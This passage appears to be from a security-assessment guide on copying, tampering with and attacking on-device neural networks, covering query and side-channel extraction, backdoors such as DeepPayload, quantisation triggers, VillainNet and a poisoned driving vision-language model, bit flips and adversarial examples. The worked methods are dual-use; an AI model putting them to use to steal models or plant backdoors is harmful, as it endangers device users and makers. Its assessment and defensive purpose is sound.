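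Suppose a model with two inputs returns probabilities of 0.269 at (0, 0), 0.731 at (1, 0) and 0.119 at (0, 1). At (0, 0) the weights are multiplied by zero, so the log-odds equal the bias, and b = log(0.269/0.731) = −1. At (1, 0) the log-odds are 1, so w₁ + b = 1 and w₁ = 2. At (0, 1) they are −2, so w₂ + b = −2 and w₂ = −1. The attacker can check the result with a fourth query at (1, 1), where the recovered model predicts log-odds of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, or a probability of 0.5.

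Rounding the answers hardly helps. With two decimals instead of three, the attacker gets b = −0.99 and w = (1.99, −1.00). If the device returns only yes or no, he needs more queries. He picks one input that gives "no" and another that gives "yes", then keeps halving the distance between them until he finds where the answer flips. In the example it flips at (0.5, 0) and (0, −1), and w·x + b must be zero at both points. This determines w and b except for a common scale factor, which has no effect on yes-or-no answers. Nayan and colleagues credit Tramèr and colleagues with the first attack that recovered parameters through queries, and note that such attacks still work when a model returns only labels.

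The number of queries grows with the number of inputs. A logistic model that took a 224 × 224 pixel colour picture would have 150,528 inputs and require 150,529 queries. According to *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), a small Google development board runs a common image model almost 400 times a second. At that speed, a device without a query limit would answer all 150,529 queries in a little over six minutes.

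### Why deep networks take far more

A deep network has many layers with a non-linear function between them, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Taking the logarithm of the odds undoes only the last step. The weights of each layer still multiply results that depend on the weights of earlier layers, so the equations are no longer linear in the unknowns. When a unit's ReLU gives zero for a query, the attacker learns nothing from that query about the exact size of the unit's weights, and does not know which units are affected. Some differences in the weights never change the answers. For example, doubling the weights and constant that feed a ReLU unit and halving the weights on its output leaves the network's behavior unchanged.

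In *Deep-learning Model Extraction through Software-based Power Side-channel*, Zhang, Ding and Fei divide extraction methods into cryptanalytic and learning-based ones. Cryptanalytic methods calculate the parameters from queries. For a ReLU network, this can mean searching for inputs at which a unit switches on, because the slope of the output changes abruptly there. Finding each of these points takes repeated queries, so a large network with many units takes many queries to extract.

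Learning-based methods train a surrogate model to imitate the victim model. The attacker collects inputs xᵢ, records the victim's answers f(xᵢ; θ), and trains a network g by minimising Σ L(g(xᵢ; φ), f(xᵢ; θ)) over its weights φ. This is ordinary training with the victim's answers in place of the correct labels yᵢ. Nayan and colleagues describe Knockoff Nets, which uses reinforcement learning to choose informative queries and requires no knowledge of the victim's training data or type of network. Other researchers have used public photographs as queries so the traffic looks natural to a monitor.

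Nayan and colleagues doubt that this is practical on small devices. They argue that even an optimised attack with 10,000 queries noticeably raises power consumption, so a defender may detect and stop it. The objection holds for queries on a victim's phone, but not for a device on the attacker's own bench, where 10,000 queries at 400 a second take 25 seconds. A limit on the number of queries helps only if the attacker cannot reset or bypass it.

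An attacker's effort depends more on the interface than on the number of queries. The door unit only opens or stays shut, so each query yields one bit, and the attacker has to put a picture in front of the camera each time. At one picture every five seconds, 10,000 queries take about 14 hours. An attacker with root access who calls the recognition code directly can submit pictures much faster, and may receive the few hundred numbers that describe each face. The assessor should therefore test the most detailed output an attacker can reach, even if the product never shows it to users.

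### What an imitation lacks

A surrogate usually agrees with the original on inputs like those it was trained on. That may be enough for a competitor, and an attacker may also be able to use the surrogate to prepare adversarial examples. But the surrogate has different weights, and its answers can differ from the original's on unusual inputs. If the original contains a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the queries, the surrogate will probably not reproduce it.

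Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to such differences. Nayan and colleagues observe that most query attacks target image models and use standard collections such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they reran ML-Doctor, a toolkit for such attacks, in its original setting, they obtained accuracies of 92 to 94 per cent. ML-Doctor is designed for an attacker who has data resembling the victim's training data, and photographs of faces are much easier to obtain than recordings from a specialised medical sensor. Nayan and colleagues also warn of "false success", in which a copy scores well without capturing what makes the original useful. An assessor should therefore compare the copy with the original on the product's difficult cases, such as faces in poor light, as well as on a general test set.

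### How computation shows in physical signals

Running time is the simplest side channel, because a layer with more multiplications generally takes longer. Nayan and colleagues describe work by Duddu and colleagues that used timing to estimate how many layers a network has.

Programs on the same processor often share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The attack in *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) relies on neural networks spending much of their time multiplying matrices in blocks. The layer sizes determine how many times the program calls the multiplication routine. Another program that can tell when the routine is in the cache can count those calls and infer the sizes.

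Traffic to the main memory reveals similar information, because the chip reads each layer's weights and writes its results. The amount of traffic roughly indicates the layer's size, unless the chip compresses data or skips zeros. Nayan and colleagues report that an attack called Hermes recovered whole models from unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the connection between a computer's processor and its graphics card.

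A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions also depend on the numbers it processes. Changing stored bits uses energy, so both signals vary slightly with how many bits are 1 or how many have just flipped. These variations can reveal individual weights, while the overall pattern of activity mainly reveals the order and types of the model's layers.

### Recovering the architecture

A network's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect. An attacker who has only the architecture cannot run the model, because he lacks the weights. *DeepTheft* (2023) infers architectures from the power readings that Intel and AMD server processors provide to software. It presents architecture recovery as a step toward stealing the weights, either by querying the model or through another side channel. Many products use a published architecture, so recovering it reveals little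 that was secret.

In *Model Extraction Attack against On-device Deep Learning with Power Side Channel*, Liu and Wang recorded power consumption during inference. According to Huang and colleagues, Liu and Wang first measured open-source models, then trained a predictor to recognise an architecture from its power trace. They report success rates of up to 96.7 per cent in a closed-world test, where the victim's architecture is normally among those the attacker has already measured, and up to 87.5 per cent in an open-world test. Huang and colleagues include the attack in a review of phone systems, but Liu and Wang tested it on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for embedded products. Their results therefore do not show how well it works on a phone, where other apps and components also draw power.

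*DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on models that a compiler has turned into machine code. A spy program fills part of the cache with its own data, waits while the model runs, then times how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the model used, and the researchers inferred the model's operations and their settings from this pattern. They report high accuracy with both the L1 cache, which normally serves a single processor core, and the last-level cache, which several cores share. The last-level attack is harder but more realistic, because the spy program need not run on the same core as the model. The team presented this at the Black Hat security conference (2024) as an attack without physical access, so a malicious app might attempt something similar on another person's device.

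TPUXtract, by Kurian and colleagues, attacks Google's Edge TPU, a neural network accelerator, by measuring its electromagnetic emissions. Earlier attacks relied on predictors trained in advance, which failed on architectures outside their training set. TPUXtract instead recovers the network one layer at a time. The attacker runs each plausible version of the next layer on the same type of chip, records the emissions, and keeps the version whose signal best matches the victim's. Each layer has 5,530 possible configurations, so recovering a layer takes about three hours.

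The researchers tested 18 published models and recovered 99.91 per cent of the layer settings on average. In MobileNet V2, they inferred 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. Analysing all 63 layers of this model would take about eight days. The accuracy figure does not cover all the connections between layers. When a layer combined the results of two earlier ones, the researchers assumed that the attacker would guess the connections correctly. The attacker must also be able to load his own models onto the target device. If secure boot prevents this, he would have to collect his reference signals on a development board with the same chip, and those signals may not match the target's as well.

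### Recovering the weights

An attacker can recover weights from a device's power use or emission by feeding it known inputs and testing guesses about one weight at a time. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by the inputs 1, 3 and 5, and its emission rises with the number of 1s in the binary result. If the weight is 3, the products are 3, 9 and 15, which contain two, two and four 1s. If the weight is 5, the products are 5, 15 and 25, which contain two, four and three 1s. A signal that stays level and then rises therefore fits a weight of 3. Real signals are much noisier, so the attacker repeats the measurement with many inputs and calculates which guess's predictions correlate best with the recordings.

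In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues recovered neural networks from microcontrollers, the simple processors in small appliances, using only timing and electromagnetic signals. In *SCA Strikes Back*, they report recovering the layers, neurons, activation functions (the non-linear steps) and weights with known random inputs and no training data. Kurian and colleagues, who were presenting a competing method, report that the attack did not recover the constants added in each layer or several settings of convolutional layers, which scan a picture with small grids of weights. They also report that weight recovery failed on the more powerful of the two chips tested, a 32-bit model. These limits matter to anyone applying the result to a phone or car.

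In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues took the same approach to graphics processors, which are harder targets because they run many calculations at once. They attacked EfficientNet-B0, a published image network, on two Nvidia boards, assuming the attacker already knew its architecture. On the Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 parameters from two layers after ten days of recording. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports that they collected about 15 million traces in that time. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters from one layer after one day of recording. Preparing the recordings for analysis took another day or two in each case.

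After that, each weight took five or six minutes to calculate. At six minutes each, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, although an attacker can divide the work among many. Later layers on the Orin Nano are harder because the chip combines four weights in one step, so an attacker must test 2³² combinations at a time. The researchers say extracting the full model was beyond their resources but not those of a well-funded company or state. They filled the network with random weights, so they did not steal a trained commercial model. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which a manufacturer cannot do once it has sold the device to the attacker.

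Attackers can also obtain weights through memory remanence. Memory chips lose their contents gradually after the power goes off, and cold slows the loss. A cold-boot attack reads what is left without relying on the operating system for access. Kurian and colleagues list a 2021 cold-boot attack on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator. The attackers recovered the weights and the general shape of the network, but not the type or settings of each layer, so they still had many possible architectures to search. TPUXtract recovers those layer details but not the weights.

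| Study | Hardware | Signal | What the attackers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wang | Jetson Nano | Power | Architecture, up to 96.7% (closed-world) or 87.5% (open-world) |
| *DeepCache* | Processor running compiled models | Cache use | Architecture, with "high accuracy" |
| *TPUXtract* | Google Edge TPU | Electromagnetic | 99.91% of layer settings, no weights |
| *CSI NN* | Two microcontrollers | Timing, electromagnetic | Architecture and weights of small networks, with gaps |
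| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano and Orin Nano | Electromagnetic | 9,564 and 316 parameters, with the architecture known |
| 2021 cold-boot attack | Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 | Memory remanence | Weights and general shape, no layer types |

The percentages can't be used to rank the attacks, because the researchers measured different things. *Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) found that physical side-channel attacks depend heavily on the platform and are based on different assumptions about the attacker. A result on the Edge TPU is therefore weak evidence about a phone's accelerator.

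Attackers can also combine side-channel signals with queries, so a partial leak can be useful even when it doesn't yield a complete model. In *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2024) studied how side-channel information from a device can help an attacker train a surrogate. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024) combined side-channel signals with queries to copy models that return only a label. Adversarial examples prepared on their copies also worked on the originals in 95.8 and 96.7 per cent of cases, close to the rate for an attacker with the real weights.

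### Attempts to repeat published attacks

Nayan and colleagues tested how much of this research other people could use. Two graduate students in cybersecurity had up to a week to get each project's published code working. Their overview includes 14 attacks based on hardware signals or memory traffic. Three had public code, and the team marked two of those as reproduced. Of seven query attacks, four had public code and three of those worked. An attack without public code may still work, and a skilled laboratory can write its own code, but the attack is harder for everyone else to carry out.

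The team could not get the reproduced attacks to work on models from real apps. DeepSniffer, which infers a network's layers from memory activity, matched its published results on the original test models but failed to infer the layers of the team's own models because the log files were incompatible. It also requires a new predictor for each type of device. The code for DeepSteal, which uses induced bit flips to learn about weights, supported only four outdated hardware architectures, so the team couldn't run their models with it. ML-Doctor accepts models in one PyTorch format. Only eight of the roughly 3,000 distinct models the team had collected from apps were in that format, and none of the eight would load.

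Most of these failures involve file formats and old software, so they are better evidence of the tools' limits than of the apps' security. An attacker who wants one valuable model can rewrite a tool for it. But the results suggest that few people will use these methods against ordinary products as long as many apps contain readable models.

The team also measured energy use on a computer with an Intel processor. It rose from 0.45 to 29.98 joules with DeepSniffer and from 0.70 to 33.81 joules with ML-Doctor. Encrypting and decrypting a model used 3.28 joules. A phone battery typically holds about 50,000 joules, so 30 joules would hardly matter even on a victim's phone. For query attacks, the computing work is a greater burden. Nayan and colleagues estimate that it grows with m × d × e, where m is the number of queries, d the number of weights in the surrogate, and e the number of passes through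 the collected answers during training. The attacker can do this training on his own computer after finishing the queries.

### Products that deserve these tests

If the model file is readable or a memory search has produced a working copy, these tests can't make the finding much worse, and the money is better spent elsewhere. They are useful when the maker claims that nobody can copy the model.

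Query tests need few enough resources to run on almost any product that makes this claim. If the model is a logistic regression or similarly simple, and users can choose its inputs and see its scores, the assessor should treat the weights as public. For a deep network, a tester can train a surrogate with a fixed number of queries and report how often it agrees with the original. This test is most useful when the model does something public models cannot, because a competitor has little reason to copy an ordinary face detector.

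Cache tests make sense for devices that run software from several parties on one processor, such as phones. The door unit is one of these devices if the building's management can install a delivery app on it. A spy program can't run on a camera that runs only its maker's signed software, unless an attacker has already broken in.

Power and electromagnetic tests require a specialised laboratory. They are worth the cost for a valuable model that the maker will sell in large numbers and keep unchanged for years, particularly if its protection depends on a TEE or encrypted memory. Small networks on microcontrollers are also worth testing, because they have few weights and run in a predictable order. For a large network on a graphics processor, the published evidence justifies testing for leakage, but does not yet justify assuming that an ordinary thief could extract the whole model. If a product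 keeps its weights in a separate, unencrypted memory chip, the maker should also test for memory remanence.

Signals can also expose the user's data. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used electromagnetic emission from the Edge TPU to recover a network's inputs rather than the network itself. They give biometric features and medical images as examples of what such devices process. The door unit's inputs are residents' faces, so a laboratory that measures its emission should check whether the faces can be recovered, even if the model came from a public collection.

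## Checking whether the model or its surroundings can be altered

Tampering means altering the model, its code or its inputs on the device so that the model behaves differently. It requires write access, whereas copying a model requires only read access. Most published studies look at how to change a model without disrupting its normal behaviour. An assessor also has to ask how the changed version would reach a customer.

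In the door unit, an attacker could change the model's graph (its operations and the connections between them), its weights, the code that prepares the picture, the code that acts on the result, or single bits in memory while the model runs.

### Adding a branch to a finished model

Attackers usually plant a backdoor during training, by adding a trigger, such as a coloured square, to some of the training pictures and giving those pictures the wrong label. This doesn't work directly on a shipped model, because the common mobile formats support inference but not training. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) instead left the original network unchanged and added a second path beside it.

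The second path contains a small network, the trigger detector, which looks for a chosen object anywhere in the picture. If f(x) is the original answer, t is the answer the attacker wants, and m is 1 when the detector finds the trigger and 0 when it does not, the altered model returns

m·t + (1 − m)·f(x)

Neural networks have no "if" statement, but multiplying by 0 or 1 has the same effect. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the attacker's target output t is 0.01 for "cat" and 0.99 for "dog". Without the trigger, m is 0 and the output stays at 0.9 and 0.1. With the trigger, m is 1 and the output becomes t, so the model classifies the picture as a dog. Li and colleagues give the example of a security camera that ignores a trespasser holding the trigger object.

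The detector does not depend on the original network, so an attacker can train it once and add it to many models. The researchers tested it on photographs that 30 people took of three kinds of trigger in ordinary surroundings. It found 89.3 per cent of the warning icons shown on a phone screen, 73.2 per cent of the face masks and 58.1 per cent of the handwritten letters "T". The paper's headline success rate of 93.5 per cent also counts correct results on pictures without the icon, so 89.3 per cent is the better estimate of how often showing the icon works. On five well-known image networks, adding the detector lowered normal accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points and added less than two milliseconds per picture.

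The team then ran the attack automatically on 116 Android apps and succeeded with 54. They counted an attack as successful if the app still ran normally with the altered model, and did not count how often the trigger worked in each app. Of the 62 failures, 34 were apps that would not run after being repackaged. The other 28 failed because the tool could not handle the model's format or input, which an attacker could fix with more work.

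*Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* retested DeepPayload with much worse results. ResNet50 lost 36.7 points of normal accuracy and VGG16 lost 35.0, whereas Li and colleagues had measured a loss of 0.9 for each. The retest used the handwritten "T", which is harder to detect, but two smaller networks lost only 5.7 and 7.8 points with the same trigger. The paper suggests that deeper networks are more sensitive to the added module, which is hard to explain because the module does not change the original network's calculation. A mismatch in pixel scaling seems at least as likely, because the detector receives pictures already prepared for the host network, and the standard versions of ResNet50 and VGG16 expect a different scaling from the two smaller networks. Users would soon notice a model that had lost half its accuracy.

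### Changing the weights

The same paper presents BARWM, an attack that keeps the graph and changes the weights. The attacker rebuilds a trainable copy from the model file and collects pictures that fit the model's labels. He hides a text string in some of the pictures, as a faint pattern that differs from picture to picture, and gives those pictures the label he wants. He then retrains the copy and converts it back to the mobile format.

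The team searched 38,387 Android apps, extracted 89 models and attacked the 11 image classifiers whose purpose and labels they fully understood. On average, the backdoor worked on 96.38 per cent of triggered pictures and reduced normal accuracy from 91.22 to 91.15 per cent. On the same models, DeepPayload worked on 83.88 per cent of triggered pictures and reduced normal accuracy to 87.90 per cent.

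Accuracy changed much more in some models than the averages suggest. A pneumonia classifier fell from 90.06 to 85.26 per cent, while a traffic-sign model rose from 96.64 to 99.63 per cent, presumably because the new pictures served as extra training. On four public networks, BARWM lowered accuracy by between 2.7 and 8.8 points. The success rates were measured on digital picture files, so they are weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a product that takes its input through a camera.

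*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attack that avoids retraining the victim's model, which would take images and computing time. The attacker trains a very narrow network, typically one neuron or channel wide in each layer, to react to the trigger, then writes it over a slice of the same size in the victim's network. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture but not its existing weights, and can reuse the narrow network in any model with that architecture.

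TYPHON, a 2026 attack by Yujin Huang and others, requires no training. According to Huang and colleagues, it rebuilds a writable copy of the model and calculates the malicious weights directly. It can lower the model's accuracy or add a backdoor without spoiling its answers to ordinary inputs. A simplified example, not TYPHON's own calculation, shows why arithmetic can be enough. Suppose the last layer computes the score for "resident" as 3a + 0b, where a and b are outputs of the previous layer and b is almost zero for ordinary faces. Changing the second weight from 0 to 9 hardly affects ordinary faces, but any picture that makes b large now gets a high score. Finding such a weight among millions that affect one another is difficult, and Huang and colleagues name this as the method's main limit.

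Another attack, MalModel, hides a malicious payload among a model's parameters, turning an Android app into malware. The main danger seems to be to the phone and its data rather than to the model's answers. A virus scanner that examines only program code could miss the payload.

### Backdoors that stay dormant during testing

A developer may test a full-precision model, find nothing wrong, and then activate a backdoor by compressing it. Ma and colleagues, whose work Huang and colleagues summarise, prepared models in which the rounding errors of standard 8-bit quantisation do this. With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 10, as in the earlier example, a weight of 0.509 becomes 35 and comes back as 0.50, while a weight of 0.511 becomes 36 and comes back as 0.52, so a difference of 0.002 grows to 0.02. An attacker who chooses many weights close to rounding boundaries can make the errors combine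 to produce the behaviour he wants. Testers therefore have to examine the compressed model that goes into the product as well as the original.

A backdoor can also depend on driving conditions. Some systems use a SuperNet, a family of networks of different sizes that share one set of weights. A car might run a large, accurate subnetwork when driving slowly through a storm and a small, fast one in sunshine. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) confined a backdoor to one subnetwork, so that it would be active only when the car selected that subnetwork.

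The shared weights make this difficult. When the researchers poisoned a SuperNet in the ordinary way, the backdoor worked in practically every subnetwork, and testing any one of them would have revealed it. VillainNet therefore trains the target and the other subnetworks towards opposite goals, by minimising

δ · L(f(x*; θ′), y) + p · L(f(x*; θₜ), y*)

Here x* is a picture with the trigger, y is its correct label and y* is the attacker's label. The target subnetwork has weights θₜ, and another subnetwork, chosen at random, has weights θ′. The first term trains the other subnetwork to give the correct label, and the second trains the target to give the attacker's label. The factor δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the two subnetworks differ, for example in how much computation they require, so subnetworks similar to the target are penalized less for sharing its backdoor. The constant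 p, which the researchers set to 3, balances the two terms.

They tested two SuperNets on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of everyday objects, and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. With the smaller SuperNet and the traffic signs, the backdoor worked on 75.0 to 99.3 per cent of triggered pictures in the targeted subnetwork, depending on which subnetwork they targeted, and on less than 5 per cent in the other subnetworks used for comparison. The targeted subnetworks still recognised at least 94 per cent of normal signs. The paper's summary gives a success rate of about 99 per cent, which matches the better cases. The backdoor was not always confined to the targeted subnetwork. In one run with the larger SuperNet on CIFAR-10, it also worked 72.3 per cent of the time in the largest subnetwork.

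Oygenblik and colleagues estimate that a tester would have to try 66 subnetworks on average to find the backdoor. The number ranged from about 15 to 250 across twelve versions of the attack, and was below 30 for half of them. The estimate assumes that the tester has pictures containing the trigger, because the researchers counted a subnetwork as detectable when it responded unusually strongly to those pictures. Finding the backdoor is harder for a tester who doesn't know the trigger. A SuperNet can have 10¹⁹ possible subnetworks, but a real car probably uses very few of them. If the maker can list the ones that the selection code can choose, a tester can examine each of them.

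The researchers used a coloured square added to picture files as their trigger, and did not attack a car or any other production system. The attacker in their scenario starts far from the vehicle, by publishing a poisoned SuperNet, working for the developer, or infecting the training servers.

### Altering the code around the model

An attacker can also change the model's input without altering the model file. Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Sang and colleagues, who repackaged Android apps with extra code in the preprocessing step. The code changed how the app resized or rotated a picture or normalised its colours, which made the model less accurate and slower. For example, if a model is designed for pixel values between 0 and 1, skipping the division by 255 gives it numbers 255 times too large.

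The decision code that runs after the model is just as exposed. Suppose the door unit opens at a similarity of 0.70 and a stranger scores 0.62 against one of the residents. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 lets in the stranger and anyone else who scores at least that high against a resident. Adding the stranger's own template also lets them in, but is harder to notice because the unit's behaviour towards everyone else barely changes. Many classifiers keep their category names in a separate text file, where swapping two lines is enough to make a sign reader report the wrong sign. An attacker who opens the case might also try fault injection to make the chip skip the threshold comparison.

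None of these changes requires any knowledge of machine learning. An assessor who checks only the model file will miss all of them.

### Flipping single bits in memory

A program may be able to change a model's memory even when the operating system does not let it write there. Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges in rows of cells. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows so frequently that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge, which changes the bits they store.

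Flipping a single bit can change a model's weight substantially. An 8-bit weight of 5 is 00000101 in binary, and in the usual notation for signed numbers the top bit stands for −128. Flipping that bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 0, this changes the weight from 0.10 to −2.46. Full-precision weights are vulnerable in a different way because they store a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and flipping the sign bit turns it into −0.5.

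Attackers can flip the bits in only some memory cells, so researchers have tried to reduce the number of flips an attack requires. In one experiment, flipping 14 of more than 58 million bits reduced a quantised image network's accuracy from 85 per cent to the level of random guessing. In later work, flipping two sign bits was enough to remove practically all of ResNet50's accuracy, and to reduce a 30-billion-parameter language model's score on a reasoning test from 78 per cent to zero. A 2025 attack plants a backdoor in a full-precision model with one flip. *Deep-TROJ* (2024) instead interferes with the addresses of the memory blocks that hold the weights, so that inference uses the wrong block.

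These numbers show how much damage a flip does once the attacker has hit the right bit, but how easily he can hit it depends on the hardware. In one demonstration on working computers with DDR3 and DDR4 memory, the types found in desktop machines and servers, researchers planted backdoors with as few as 11 flips. They did this while the victim was still fine-tuning the model, so they attacked a training system rather than an end device. Phones mostly use low-power memory of a different design, and the results do not show how many useful flips an attacker could get in a phone, camera or car.

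A device's owner has little reason to flip bits in the model's weights, since replacing the file is far easier. Bit flips make more sense for a malicious app on someone else's phone, where the sandbox stops the app from writing to other apps' files. The change disappears when the phone next loads the weights from storage.

### Getting the altered version onto somebody else's device

An attacker who alters a model on their own phone usually harms nobody else. The 54 apps in the DeepPayload study therefore show that altered models run, but not that any other user would have received one. Altering one's own device can still harm others who rely on its output. If a bank accepts the result of a liveness check that runs on the customer's phone, a dishonest customer only has to alter that phone. Similarly, car owners can harm the manufacturer by altering their own cars to unlock driving features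 they have not paid for.

An attacker who repackages an app has to sign it with his own key, so Android will not install it as an update to the original. To reach another person, he must persuade them to do a fresh install, usually from outside the official store. Li and colleagues mention two easier routes that they did not measure. An attacker who controls the network connection may be able to substitute a different model when an app downloads its own, and a malicious app can replace a model kept in shared storage. An assessor can test both routes on a single device by substituting a harmlessly altered model and checking whether the app loads it.

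An attacker can also alter the model by breaking into the device remotely. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* outlines an attack that uses a flaw in an image-decoding library to run commands on the victim's computer and then overwrites part of the model. It also warns that a computer virus could spread between devices and do the same on each. An attacker with that much control could instead steal data or switch the product off, so altering the model mainly appeals to someone who wants the device to keep working and fail only when he chooses.

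An attacker who uses the supplier route does not have to deliver the altered model to the device, because the manufacturer installs and signs it. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) assumes that a carmaker gets its model for interpreting road scenes from a malicious third party. In its example, the trigger is a football in the street, which makes the model recommend accelerating, possibly towards the children playing with it. Without a football the model drives well, so it would pass the usual performance tests. Quantisation backdoors and VillainNet also fit this route, as does a poisoned update signed with a stolen key, and secure boot accepts all of them because their signatures are valid.

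Brief physical access matters most for products that hang on a wall or stand in a garage. An installer with the service password and ten minutes at the door unit may be able to replace a file. Whether the unit detects the change depends partly on where the file is stored. Start-up checks normally cover the system software, but if the maker delivers models as separate downloads or keeps the threshold in a settings file, these may be in ordinary storage that the checks do not cover.

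### Which checks reveal tampering

The simplest check is to compare the hash of the model on the device with the hash of the maker's original. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and it changes if anybody alters even one bit of the file. Some products run this check at start-up. In MMGuard, for instance, which Huang and colleagues describe as a form of model authorisation, the app does not run a model whose hash is wrong. But the checking code is also on the device, so somebody who can rewrite the app can remove it. For an assessment, it is safer to copy the files off the device and calculate the hashes on another computer.

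Without an original to compare with, the tester has to look for signs of alteration. DeepPayload adds operations to the graph that do not belong in an image classifier, such as a second path from input to output. BARWM does not change the graph, but its retraining slightly shifts the outputs for almost every picture. An older copy of the same version of the app is enough to show this shift. Comparing outputs is much less effective against DeepPayload, because it returns the original answer whenever its detector finds no trigger.

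Some checks flag weights outside the normal range. They would catch the jump from 0.5 to 10³⁸ but not a change of sign. *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models* (2024) presents a technique that keeps altered weights within the original distribution to get past simple range checks. To find bit flips, the device has to recalculate the hash of the weights in memory while it is running, which takes time and battery power.

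| What the attacker changed | Hash of the model file | Outputs on ordinary pictures | A check that can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph (DeepPayload) | Different | Almost always the same | Look for extra operations |
| Weights (BARWM) | Different | Slightly different | Compare outputs with an older copy |
| Preprocessing code | Same | Different, if the test starts with the raw picture | Hash the program code as well |
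| Threshold, labels or templates | Same | Same scores, different decisions | Compare the settings and list of enrolled people with the maker's and owner's records |
| Bits in memory | Same | Depends on the bit | Hash the weights in memory |
| Model, before delivery to the maker | Same as the maker's copy | Same as the maker's copy | Test the converted model and every subnetwork in use |

The case in the last row is the hardest to deal with because the reference copy also contains the backdoor. Hashes can show only that the model hasn't changed since the maker approved it. Whether it was sound at that point depends on where the maker got it and how thoroughly somebody tested it, so an assessor should ask for the supplier's name and the test records along with the hashes.

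A tester can check the door unit by changing one thing at a time on a spare unit and restarting it after each change. The tester might alter a single weight, then the threshold, then the code that crops the face, and record whether the unit refuses to start, reports an error or runs as before. If it runs as before, the report should state what access the change required, since an installer with a service password is a much more likely attacker than someone who has to open the case and rewrite a memory chip.

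## What a copied model lets an attacker do to other devices

An attacker can use a copied model to prepare an input that other people's devices will get wrong, harming those people without altering their devices.

### Computing the change

The calculation resembles training. A developer keeps the picture x fixed and adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error L(f(x; θ), y). An attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to increase the error. He needs the gradient ∇L, which here is a list with one number for each value in the picture, showing how fast the error rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method, which Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, credit to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, uses only the signs of these numbers:

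x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Every value in the picture moves by the same small amount ε, upwards if that raises the error and downwards if it doesn't.

A linear model shows why such small changes matter. Suppose a model computes the score w·x + b from 10,000 inputs, its weights have an average absolute value of 0.1, and the attacker wants to lower the score. He moves each input by ε = 0.01 against the sign of its weight. One input lowers the score by only 0.001 on average, but together they lower it by

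ε·Σ|wᵢ| = 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.1 = 10

The attack lowers a score of 5 to −5. If the score is the log-odds of "resident", the probability of "resident" falls from 99.3 to 0.7 per cent. Each pixel changes by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than three of the 255 steps in an ordinary picture file. Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because the contributions of the pixels would mostly cancel. If every weight is 0.1 in size, each of the 10,000 pixels contributes 0.001, and the typical total shift is 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, a hundredth of the attacker's shift of 10. The attacker does better only because he knows the signs of the weights, which he can read from the copy.

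In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so stronger methods take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and keep the total change within a limit. In a targeted attack, which is generally harder, the attacker seeks a particular wrong answer y* by lowering the error for y* instead of raising the error for the right answer.

### Restoring the gradients

An attacker usually cannot compute the gradient ∇L directly from a model copied from a phone app. TensorFlow Lite, the most common mobile format, has no function for computing gradients because inference doesn't need them. Converting a model to that format also introduces 8-bit numbers and special operations for which the usual training libraries have no gradient either.

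An attacker could estimate the gradient by slightly changing one input value at a time. For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, each gradient takes 150,528 extra runs of the model. At 400 runs a second, a 400-step attack would take about 42 hours per picture. More efficient estimation methods need fewer runs, but using a model that supports direct gradient computation is far quicker.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, built a tool called REOM that restores this ability. It translates the model into ONNX, an open exchange format, and from there into PyTorch, which can compute gradients. Existing converters managed this for only 16 of the 244 models that the team had taken from Google Play apps. REOM repairs the three things that most often stopped them:

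- It converts the quantised weights back to ordinary decimals in advance and removes the operations that did this during inference.
- It replaces special mobile operations with combinations of basic ones. Quantising a value, for example, becomes a division, an addition and a limit on the range.
- For an operation it does not recognise, it looks for a standard one with a similar name and accepts it if the two give nearly the same outputs on 100 test inputs.

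With these repairs, 226 of the 244 models converted. The other 18 contained customised or obsolete operations for which REOM found no equivalent. In the nine image classifiers the team tested, conversion changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues then created adversarial examples using the converted copies and tested them on the original models. For comparison, they created others using surrogates made by retraining similar public models. With the largest change to the input they allowed, examples from the converted copies fooled the nine originals in 96 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 41 per cent for those from the surrogates. The gap was wider for targeted attacks, where examples from the copies succeeded in 72 to nearly 100 per cent of cases and those from the surrogates in no more than 11 per cent.

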